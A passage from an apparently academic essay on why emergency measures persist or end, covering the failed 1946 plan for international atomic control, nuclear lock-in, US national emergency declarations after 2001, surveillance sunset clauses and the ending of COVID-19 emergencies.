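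For about a year after Hiroshima, though, official American policy was to give up national control of atomic energy altogether.

### One owner for the world's uranium

Before the first nuclear test, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Harry Truman that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" (Weiner, 2023, *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*). In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed international control. The Soviet government agreed to discuss it, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution.

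The diplomat Dean Acheson asked a panel to work out an American position. It was led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, and its most influential member was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, rejected the obvious solution of banning bombs and sending inspectors to check. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to notice small amounts of material being diverted inside factories that each government owned, staffed and had reason to protect.

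The panel proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or run all uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium. Countries could keep safer work, such as medical isotopes and small research reactors, under licence. This would have made cheating much easier to recognise, because no government would have had an innocent reason to run its own enrichment plant. Under a ban on weapons alone, an inspector who found such a plant would have had to prove what it was for. The Authority would also have spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its soil would have gained little, and other countries would have had perhaps a year to react before it had bombs.

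This drastic measure would have permanently taken an industry away from every state. It was never adopted, but it might have become routine administration, as the ozone treaty later did.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones (2025) quotes in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. He kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

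Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and then discuss how to enforce the ban. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto. Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States, which had the only bombs, about nine of them, would have disarmed in return for a promise. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans stayed armed.

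The United States exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, while the delegates were still negotiating. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without its clause on the veto, which critics often blame. Acheson thought the clause pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rules. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, days before the commission voted. Truman was also cautious, telling Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

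### Secrecy, launch authority and alert

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while the commission was still in session. Under the Act, information about designing atomic weapons or producing their explosive material is secret from the moment it exists until the government decides to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out part of a bomb design at home from public sources may not publish it.

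The government tested this reading in 1979, when it obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified documents and interviews. Six months later a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court has decided whether the US Constitution allows the rule.

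Civil nuclear power moved into normal politics. Congress opened it to private companies in 1954, and people now fight over power stations in licensing hearings, courts and budget debates. Weapons information remained under exceptional controls, set by a law that Congress passed in the usual way and that has no sunset clause.

The US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman barred the military from dropping another atomic bomb without his express permission. This protects the public from a reckless general, but no law requires the president to consult Congress, the defence secretary or anyone else, even before striking first. Officers may still refuse an order they believe to be illegal. Since 2016, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill to require a declaration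 of war before a first nuclear strike, but it has never passed. Other countries have comparable arrangements. *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility* (Walker, 2020) notes that a new British prime minister writes a private letter telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has wiped out the government.

Permanent alert began later, in 1957, when the US Air Force started keeping loaded bombers beside runways with crews close by, for fear of a surprise attack. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in September 1991, but about 400 land-based missiles and part of the submarine fleet remain ready to fire. Russia knows where the missile silos are, so a president who believed an attack was coming might have less than ten minutes to launch the missiles before they were destroyed.

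That deadline is now the main practical argument for sole authority, because a committee could not meet in time. The need to hide how the system would work under attack justifies much of the secrecy. Anyone who wants to remove one of these measures therefore has to argue about the others too.

### National survival against human survival

Nathan Sears counted the ozone treaty as a success, but in his doctoral dissertation he asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for the security and survival of humankind. He called this "macrosecuritization failure". Unlike Wæver, who worried about too much emergency action, Sears worried about too little.

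In Sears's theory, two accounts of security compete. In the humanity-wide account, the weapon itself is the threat and joint control is the remedy. In the national account, the threat is a rival state. Deogin (2024), restating Sears in *Against Aschenbrenner*, describes the remedies for that threat as military force, deterrence and the balance of power. No world body has the authority to act for humanity, so the great powers decide between the two accounts. When they are rivals, they adopt the national account because each fears the other more than it fears the shared danger.

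Sears names three variables that affect the outcome: how stable the distribution of power between states is, the influence and aims of the domestic groups pushing each account, and what political leaders believe about the threat. All three were unfavourable to international control in 1946. The American monopoly was widely expected to be temporary. In the United States, prestigious scientists favoured international control, but the senators who wanted to guard "the secret" could vote on the matter. The Soviet Union had no public debate. That September, Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

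The dissertation compares atomic energy between 1942 and 1946 with the Biological Weapons Convention, negotiated between 1968 and 1972, and with artificial intelligence since 2014. The biological case is a useful contrast because the great powers did agree to ban a whole class of weapons. But agreement was easier there, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for them and the United States still had nuclear weapons. Agreement alone also gave little protection, since the convention included no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

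Not everyone accepts the theory or its goal. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, consider existing explanations of these failures unconvincing and ad hoc. They look to ideas about time instead, since warning of extinction means asking people to see humanity's time as finite. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that writers on existential risk embrace the protective side of "security" as common sense. The Soviet reply to Baruch illustrates their concern, because Soviet diplomats expected an American-led majority to run the Authority and saw a proposal to protect humanity as a way to extend American power.

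Sears's theory fits 1946 well but the 1990s less well. In the 1990s, rivalry between Washington and Moscow was weaker than at any time since the Second World War, yet the born-secret rule, the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and the practice of keeping missiles on alert all survived. Something besides rivalry must have kept them in place.

### Late agreement and rare catastrophe

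The political scientist Matthew Rendall builds on Sears to explain what that was. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026), he asks how a technology that endangers human existence gets adopted and then locked in.

Part of Rendall's answer is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, careers and policies depend on it, and changing course has become slow and expensive. Rendall argues that in 1945 and 1946 people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity or called for extraordinary measures. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

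The dates support him. A war fought with the nine bombs of 1946 would have been terrible but could not have ended civilisation. In January 1953, two months after the first hydrogen bomb test, Truman warned Stalin that war now meant "ruin for your regime and your homeland" (quoted in Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, which reviews a history by David Holloway). The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in 1954 that a nuclear war would destroy world civilisation, and his colleagues made him take it back. By then the United States had well over a thousand warheads and an industry making more. Still, Stimson's warning came in time and was clear enough, so the failure in 1946 had more to do with each government's fear of being cheated than with ignorance of the danger.

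Rendall also describes a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which rare, enormous dangers get less attention than they deserve. Suppose that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse, and that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president serving a four-year term faces a risk of about 4%, which is easy to leave to a successor. Every later president faces the same 4% and has the same reason to wait, but over a century the risk is about 63%, because the chance of getting through all hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

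Surveys suggest that people seldom make this calculation consciously. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, but few list it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that Americans saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about, while they saw unemployment as a present problem. None of this requires people to like the weapons. Weiner writes that Americans often found them distasteful even while embracing nuclear threats.

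Rendall compared deterrence to big cars and cheap flights in an earlier article, *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, because it gives people alive now a better chance of dying of natural causes while later generations bear most of the burden. This argument holds even if deterrence works for a long time, so he doesn't need to show that its defenders are wrong about the present.

He does need the yearly risk to stay above some minimum. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call the eventual failure of deterrence a "statistical near-certainty", which holds for any constant yearly risk. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a twentieth every year, the cumulative risk would level off at about 18%. Nobody can measure the actual risk, and with arms limits lapsing it is hard to argue that it is falling steadily.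 But a government that could keep lowering it would avoid near-certain failure without disarming.

### Why nuclear states stop reconsidering

William Walker examines the same persistence within the state. He distinguishes entrenchment, which people can still reverse, from embeddedness, which strongly resists reversal, and from permanence, which nobody could undo on a human timescale. Walker lists six marks of a state in which nuclear weapons are embedded. It has built an industry and bases for them, written them into its military doctrine, and entered an arms competition with its rivals. It has made them part of its national identity and justified them with an official story that becomes dogma. Finally, other powers have accepted its arsenal as a fact. Of today's nine nuclear-armed states, only North Korea still lacks that acceptance.

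Jacques Hymans defines embeddedness more narrowly, as a state's persistent failure to reconsider having a nuclear arsenal. He traces this failure to the metaphor of the bomb as a kind of god, with mysterious powers to protect and destroy. Officials and citizens who talk about the bomb this way don't weigh its costs and benefits as they ordinarily would. He finds this language in the United States, India, Pakistan and North Korea. He also studies senior officials who lost their faith in the bomb, such as General George Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces until 1994 and later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons.

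If Hymans is right, a leader who stopped believing could reopen the question. Ronald Reagan came close. At Reykjavik in 1986 he and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because of Reagan's missile defence programme. Reagan's military chiefs and Margaret Thatcher were alarmed that he had discussed it at all. The episode favours Walker's account, in which five or six other supports remain even if a leader changes his mind. Hymans's account better explains why so few officials raise the question while in office. Walker himself observes that people who challenge deterrence risk disqualifying themselves from nuclear policy-making.

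Lewis-Jones gives a related explanation. He argues that nuclear states hold on to their weapons because disarming would upset their sense of who they are. He also thinks governments will not put humanity's survival first until they see it as part of their own national security, which in effect concedes that the national account prevails.

### South Africa, the Soviet collapse and the warhead cuts

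South Africa is the obvious counterexample. It secretly built a small arsenal in the 1970s and 1980s, dismantled it around 1990 and told the world in 1993. Walker counts seven warheads but argues that South Africa had not made them into usable military weapons and showed none of the six marks. These marks can be observed before anyone knows whether a state will keep its bombs, which reduces the risk of circularly defining "fully fledged" nuclear states as those that do. South Africa's arsenal, for example, was secret, so it could not become a source of public pride, and no foreign government had formally accepted it.

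Circumstances also helped, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the white government expected to hand over power. But the government kept the decision out of normal politics by destroying the bombs and most of the records before the public knew that either existed.

The Soviet collapse of 1991 was a harder test, because one of the two largest nuclear states ceased to exist. *Structure amid change* (Budjeryn, 2026) describes how surprisingly little changed as a result. Russia became the only nuclear successor, kept parity with the United States and took over the Soviet seat on the Security Council. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads on their territory, whose launch codes Moscow had held, by the end of 1996. The arsenal outlasted the state that built it, which is strong evidence for lock-in.

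The deep cuts in warheads since the 1980s show that lock-in has limits. Governments scrapped entire categories of weapons, closed factories and cut budgets, and a president's order ended the bomber alert in a single day. Walker allows for this by saying that embedded systems change constantly in order to survive, but an argument that is compatible with an 80% cut should be used carefully. The more precise claim, which still holds, is that no state with all six marks has given up its last weapons.

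The cuts may also have made it easier to keep the rest. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* describes mutual deterrence and arms control as deeply embedded together by the end of the Cold War. An arsenal shrinking under agreed rules attracts less protest than a growing one. Those rules have now lapsed too. Less than a month after New START expired, French President Emmanuel Macron placed France's deterrent more explicitly in a European context, as Samuel notes in *Europe is too late to play the nuclear game*.

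### If deterrence has kept the peace

Perhaps governments keep nuclear weapons because the weapons deter war. The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, and Defense Priorities, an American think tank, attributes this largely to nuclear deterrence. On this view the danger never went away, so there is no reason to expect the measures against it to end.

The long peace is real, with the partial exception of Korea, where American troops fought Chinese troops before China had nuclear weapons. Its cause is harder to establish, because other possible causes, such as memories of two world wars, trade and settled borders in Europe, changed over the same decades, and we cannot observe the same period without nuclear weapons. The peace may also fail in a future crisis. In a simulated war over Taiwan that Lewis-Jones cites, 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange,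 with hundreds of millions of casualties.

Even if deterrence has worked, that would justify keeping weapons that can survive an attack and strike back, but not obviously the other exceptional measures. Britain relies on one submarine at sea, normally at several days' notice to fire, and does not seem to think this invites attack. American defenders of the president's sole authority to launch reply that allies depend on the threat of a quick first strike, which requiring a vote in Congress would weaken. That is a serious argument, and Congress could weigh it in public like any other defence question, but it has seldom tried. A Senate committee's hearing on the president's launch authority in November 2017 was the first in Congress on the subject for four decades.

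## Emergency powers after 11 September 2001 and during COVID-19

American nuclear secrecy rests on a law with no end date, but since 1976 a national emergency declared by a president has expired after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents declared emergencies under this rule after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The COVID-19 emergency lasted three years. The 2001 emergency is still in force, and President Donald Trump renewed it for the 25th time in September 2026.

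### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four earlier national emergencies were still in effect in the United States. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banking crisis in 1933, Harry Truman one during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon the other two, according to Little's account for History.com. The committee also found some 470 legal provisions that gave the president extraordinary authority in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). Most had no effect until a president declared an emergency.

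The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the four emergencies then in effect and set rules for new ones. The president must declare an emergency publicly and name the laws that grant the powers, since the Act grants none. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The president can end it at any time by proclamation.

Congress also gave itself the power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which requires a simple majority in each chamber but not the president's signature. Both chambers were supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency.

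In 1983 the Supreme Court removed the first of these checks in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*. The immigration service had let Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, stay after he overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives had used a similar power to overrule it. The Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without sending the measure to the president. In 1985 Congress therefore amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, up from 218 and 51.

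Trump declared his first border emergency in February 2019 to pay for a wall after Congress had refused most of the money. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate 59 to 41. Under the original Act, it would have ended within a month, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. President Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, and Trump declared a new one on the day he returned.

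Courts seldom limit emergency powers. Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another* that judges often treat whether an emergency exists as a political question. They are more willing to ask whether a particular law allows what the president did, and the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs on that ground in February 2026. But nearly 100 emergency provisions have no meaningful condition beyond a declared emergency, so judges have little to check.

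### About fifty emergencies

Every emergency declared under the Act lapses after a year unless it is renewed, so the Act's record is an unusually clean test of how often such deadlines end emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 78 emergencies declared between November 1979 and the start of February 2024, with their status as of June 2026. By then, presidents had ended 32 by order, sometimes because a newer emergency covered the same issue. Five had lapsed because nobody renewed them, and Congress had ended one, for COVID-19. The other 40 were still in force.

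With the emergencies declared since then, the total is about 50. Ten date from 2001 or earlier: one from 1979, five from the 1990s and four from 2001.

The oldest national emergency still in effect is the one Jimmy Carter declared ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The embassy hostages came home in January 1981, but Trump continued the emergency on 3 November 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) gives as the reason that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two governments are still carrying out the 1981 agreements. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes congressional researchers, who explain more specifically that the emergency mainly provides a legal basis for settling who owns the former Shah's disputed assets.

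Most of the emergencies on the list exist to support sanctions. A 1977 law lets the president freeze foreigners' property and block trade only after declaring an emergency, so a president who wants to sanction officials in Belarus this way has to declare one. These declarations are closer to a legal formality than to emergency politics, since few people involved think American survival is at stake.

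The old declarations can still matter, because they outlast their original purposes and presidents can reuse them. In 2014, Barack Obama ended the protections for Iraqi assets that were the original reason for a 2003 emergency, but he kept the emergency itself, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. Trump also renewed the emergency he had used to impose global tariffs in March 2026, a month after the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down.

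### The emergency of September 2001

George W. Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September 2001, in Proclamation 7463. The proclamation lets the president call reservists to active duty for up to two years and keep soldiers in service past their discharge dates. A second declaration nine days later let the government freeze the assets of people and groups it labels as terrorists. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports that every president since Bush has renewed both declarations. In the 2026 notice renewing the first, Trump gave the reason that "the terrorist threat continues".

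That reason would have been true in any year since 2001, and probably in most years before it. Presidents have also used the proclamation for problems that have little to do with the attacks. In October 2017, for example, Trump used it to let the Air Force recall retired officers to address a pilot shortage.

Congress passed a separate authorization for war, by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to none in the Senate, and Bush signed it on 18 September 2001. It allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines carried out or aided the attacks, or harboured the people who did. It has no end date and names no enemy or country. Stephanie Savell of Brown University's Costs of War project found that by 2021 presidents had cited it for operations in 22 countries. From 2014 they applied it to Islamic State, which by then had split from al-Qaeda and was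 fighting it.

The authorization also supports detention without trial at Guantánamo Bay. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could hold enemy fighters for as long as the relevant conflict lasted. The Court noted that the government had conceded that this conflict was unlikely to end with a formal ceasefire. American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 and left Afghanistan in 2021. Of the about 780 men who have been held at the base, 15 were still there in early 2025.

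Defeating a named enemy does not guarantee a quick repeal either. Congress authorized war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2002, and his government fell within seven months, but Congress did not repeal the authorization until December 2025.

### Powers with an end date

The Patriot Act of October 2001 contained sunset clauses, under which a power lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and left the other two, including Section 215, temporary.

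Section 215 let the FBI obtain a secret court order for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government secretly interpreted this to cover records of who called whom, when and for how long, for nearly every phone call in the country. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), exposed the programme in 2013. The next year a federal oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 but kept Section 215 itself. The NSA shut down the smaller replacement programme in 2019.

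When the power came up for renewal again in March 2020, the House and Senate failed to agree. The Senate passed an amended bill in May by 80 votes to 16, but House leaders dropped it after Trump threatened a veto. The FBI's power returned to its narrower pre-2001 form, though agents could keep using Section 215 for investigations already under way. The sunset clause had worked, but by then the power's best-known use had stopped and its value was in doubt.

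Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has stronger defenders. Enacted in 2008, it lets the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. It replaced parts of a programme that Bush had started in secret after the attacks. Michigan Public (2026) reports that agencies use it to monitor hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and that the government says it contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. It also collects messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

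Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for searching Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026) reports that the next deadline was 20 April 2026 and that Trump asked for 18 more months, citing military operations in Iran. Members who wanted a warrant rule held out, and *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes a late-night standoff that produced a ten-day extension. A further extension ran to 12 June, when the law lapsed for the first time since its passage. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the lapse the day before.

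The surveillance continued. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and under the statute each approval stays valid until its own expiry date, even if the statute has lapsed. The Brennan Center points out that judges settled this question in 2008, when Yahoo refused to comply during a short gap between laws and lost. The special court last approved the programme on 17 March 2026, so agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027.

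In November 2026 the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to put it into the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to act before newly elected members arrive in January. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant rule, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

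Section 702's expiry dates have forced a once-secret wartime programme into public debate every few years and given its critics something to bargain with, but so far they have not stopped the surveillance. Nobody has comparable leverage over the 2001 authorization for war, because it stays in force if Congress does nothing.

### How often sunset clauses lead to expiry

Most research on sunset clauses consists of case studies, and the cases support different conclusions. Canada's anti-terrorism law of 2001 created powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning before a judge, both set to expire after five years. Parliament voted 159 to 124 in 2007 to let them lapse. Police had never used the arrest power, which made it easier to give up. A later Parliament restored both powers in 2013.

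France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. Officials could search homes without a judge's approval and confine people to their towns. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new law added milder versions of these powers to ordinary law. That law's main powers were also temporary until parliament made them permanent in July 2021.

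Sunset clauses may also help exceptional measures pass. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills from the 2007–2008 US Congress and found that including a sunset clause made passage more likely. A legislator with doubts can vote for a temporary power and expect to revisit it. By the expiry date, however, agencies have built their work around the power and can warn of what might happen if it lapses.

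Whether emergency powers end seems to depend more on who has to act at the deadline than on the deadline itself. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president who holds the powers can renew them with a page of text, and only 5 of 78 emergencies ended because the president did not renew them. A renewal that needs a majority in two chambers can fail because members disagree about something else, as happened in 2020 and 2026. In 2019 senators proposed a bill under which a national emergency would have expired after 30 days unless Congress approved it, but it never became law (Aftergood, 2019, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*).

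### How the COVID-19 emergencies ended

COVID-19 produced several legal emergencies at once, and they ended by different routes within five weeks of one another in 2023.

Trump declared the national emergency on 13 March 2020, and Biden renewed it. Republicans in Congress proposed a joint resolution to end it immediately. The White House objected that an abrupt end would cause chaos in hospitals, and announced that it would let the emergency run until 11 May 2023. The House passed the resolution anyway in February 2023, by 229 votes to 197, and the Senate followed by 68 to 23. Biden signed it on 10 April. This is the only emergency that Congress has ended under the National Emergencies Act, and Biden had already planned to end it a month later.

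The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its rules require a committee of outside experts to review such a declaration at least every three months. On 4 May 2023 the committee advised ending it, citing falling deaths and hospital admissions and widespread immunity. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the advice the next day. He said the disease was still killing people and that he would call the experts back if it worsened. Governments had reported about 7 million deaths by then, and he estimated the true toll at 20 million or more.

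The American public health emergency mattered most for patients. The health secretary declared it on 31 January 2020 under a separate law, which limits each declaration to 90 days. Successive secretaries renewed it for more than three years before one let it expire on 11 May 2023.

When the COVID-19 emergency ended, health insurers no longer had to pay for tests, and the government stopped using a public health order, known as Title 42, to expel migrants at the border without hearing their asylum claims. States had already begun checking who still qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, after three years of receiving extra money to keep everyone enrolled. More than 20 million people lost that coverage over the following year or so, many because of missing paperwork. As with AIDS funding, the end of the emergency left some people worse off.

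Other measures survived because they rested on different laws or because people liked them. Emergency authorizations for vaccines and drugs stayed valid. In December 2024 the health secretary extended legal protection for companies that make COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments until the end of 2029. Congress has repeatedly extended the rule that lets elderly patients see a doctor by video from home. The rule began as an exception, but legislators now argue over its cost much as they do with any other benefit.

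### Other countries

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law counted 112 countries that declared emergencies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Counting how many of those emergencies have ended is harder, because some governments used constitutional powers, others relied on ordinary health law, and many issued new declarations as old ones expired.

The European sample is smaller but cleaner. A government that suspends some of its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights must notify the Council of Europe, and must do so again when the suspension ends. Ten countries, including Latvia and Georgia, gave notice of suspensions over COVID-19, and none of those suspensions is still in force. Larger countries that never gave notice also let their emergency powers lapse. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year sunset clause, and most of its temporary powers expired in March 2022. Italy's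 emergency ended the same month, and France's health emergency ended that summer.

Hungary is the clearest exception in Europe. Its government had been ruling partly by decree because of the pandemic. In May 2022, a week before those powers were due to end, parliament amended the constitution to allow the government to declare an emergency because of a war in a neighbouring country, and the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, declared one the same day. He kept renewing it for years. In Hansen's terms this was replacement, since the government kept its powers by citing the war instead of the pandemic.

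### Why the pandemic powers lapsed more readily

Health departments published figures that let the public see COVID-19 deaths falling, from about 26,000 a week in the United States in January 2021 to roughly 1,000 in the spring of 2023. But the number of deaths cannot fully explain when emergency powers end, because terrorism killed far fewer people in the United States. The research group New America counts 107 people killed there by jihadist attackers in the two decades after September 2001, while COVID-19 killed about 50,000 Americans in 2023 alone.

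The two cases differ more in what people could learn from the figures. A governor who reopened restaurants could watch hospital admissions for a month and close them again if admissions rose. Different states and countries tried different rules, so officials could compare the results. Terrorist attacks are too rare for this. A year without one could mean that the threat has gone, that the measures worked, or that the country was lucky, and the evidence that might distinguish these explanations is usually secret. An official who ends a programme just before an attack will also get the blame, even if the programme would not have stopped it.

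No one can confirm that the enemy has been defeated, because al-Qaeda could not sign a surrender that would bind its offshoots and imitators. COVID-19 has not been defeated either, and WHO ended its emergency without claiming that it had been. Its experts had to judge only whether the disease was still an extraordinary event that needed a coordinated international response. The 2001 emergency, however, is renewed on the ground that a terrorist threat continues, and a president is unlikely to say that it doesn't.

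Who bore the burden also affected how long the measures lasted. Closed schools, masks and lost income affected nearly everyone every day during the pandemic, so opposition grew quickly and one of the two main American parties took it up. Surveillance and detention after 11 September fell mostly on foreigners and Muslims, and most Americans never noticed them. Title 42 offers some support for this explanation. It turned away migrants, who could not vote, and it outlasted almost every pandemic restriction on Americans' daily lives. Health officials tried to end it in the spring of 2022, but a group of states sued and a court kept it in place.

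Emergency measures that inconvenience millions of voters can still last for years. American airline passengers had to take off their shoes at airport security from 2006 until July 2025 because of a single failed bombing in December 2001. The inconvenience lasted only a few minutes each time, and hardly anyone chose a candidate because of it.

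## Which conditions let the earlier emergencies end

Most governments gave up their pandemic powers within about three years, while American presidents still renew the emergency declared in September 2001. These two emergencies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. Adding the older cases helps a little, so the table below gives answers to the same four questions for each case. The two legal emergencies have separate rows because their outcomes were so different.

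| Case | Do officials still call it a matter of survival? | Are exceptional powers still in force? | Can people contest decisions in ordinary forums? | What happened to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Détente, 1969–1989 | Less often for trade and travel, always for weapons | Eased in the 1970s, partly returned after 1979, collapsed in Eastern Europe in 1989 | Yes in the West, hardly at all in the East | Grew until the mid-1980s |
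| Ozone | Rarely, then or now | Arguably there never were any | Yes | Shrinking, with recovery due between about 2040 and 2066 |
| AIDS | Seldom | Cuba's sanatorium rule and the US entry ban have gone, many criminal laws remain | Yes, in most countries | Still there, but treatable |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes: secrecy, sole launch authority, missiles on alert | Civil power yes, weapons seldom | Fewer warheads, but the last US-Russian limits expired in 2026 |
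| 11 September 2001 | Yes, at each annual renewal | Mostly | Surveillance yes, the rest seldom | Hard to tell, because attacks are so rare |
| COVID-19 | No | Very few | Yes | Much smaller, but still there |

These dangers all still exist, so none of the emergencies ended because the danger went away. Governments also tend to drop exceptional measures one at a time, so comparing single measures shows more than comparing whole issues. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of lock-in, yet Congress opened civil nuclear power to private companies in 1954 and President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in 1991. Prosecutors can still use AIDS laws written in the panic of the 1980s, even though AIDS is now mostly an ordinary disease.

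### Three outcomes that people confuse

People may say an emergency is over when the danger has ended, when the emergency measures have ended but the danger remains, or when the public has turned its attention to something else.

Smallpox is the standard example of a danger that ended. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Of the cases in the table, only ozone depletion is on course to end, and the ozone layer will need decades more to recover.

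COVID-19 is the clearest example of an emergency ending while the danger remained. When WHO's director-general ended the international emergency, he said the disease was still killing people. The AIDS emergency ended in the same way, but more slowly. Détente ended the Cold War emergency only in part, because governments relaxed about visits and trade but kept building missiles.

Emergency powers may remain in force after attention moves elsewhere. Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 was still legally in force forty years later, long after people had stopped fearing for the banks. Most people also stopped worrying about nuclear war after 1991, but the missiles remained on alert. On Hansen's reading, an issue that merely loses attention has not strictly been desecuritized.

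Floyd sets a higher standard in *The Morality of Security*. She argues that the people responsible must undo the emergency measures and also try to repair the relationships the emergency damaged, which makes a relapse less likely. Few of the exits described here meet that standard. The United States, for example, has released hundreds of men from Guantánamo Bay without charge but has done very little to make amends.

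### Testing seven conditions

None of the seven candidate conditions is necessary, because for each one, at least one emergency measure ended without it, though most of them help in some circumstances.

**A remedy or substitute exists.** This condition helps end an emergency. Drugs did more than anything else to make AIDS an ordinary issue, and vaccines did much the same for COVID-19. But Cuba began letting people leave its sanatoria about three years before combination treatment arrived, and the US entry ban lasted 13 years after it. A remedy mainly changes what people argue about, because patients want the drugs and somebody has to pay for them. Nobody has found an equivalent for terrorism or another country's missiles.

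**It helps greatly when all sides can read an indicator of the danger.** Pandemic officials could watch hospital admissions, and satellites let each superpower count the other's launchers. Counting weapons reassures people only up to a point, because they also fear a decision to use them, which satellites cannot detect. Where nobody can measure the danger, people can sometimes measure whether an emergency power is useful. Canada's Parliament dropped a preventive arrest power that police had never used, and American surveillance of phone records lost much of its support once it appeared to have produced so little.

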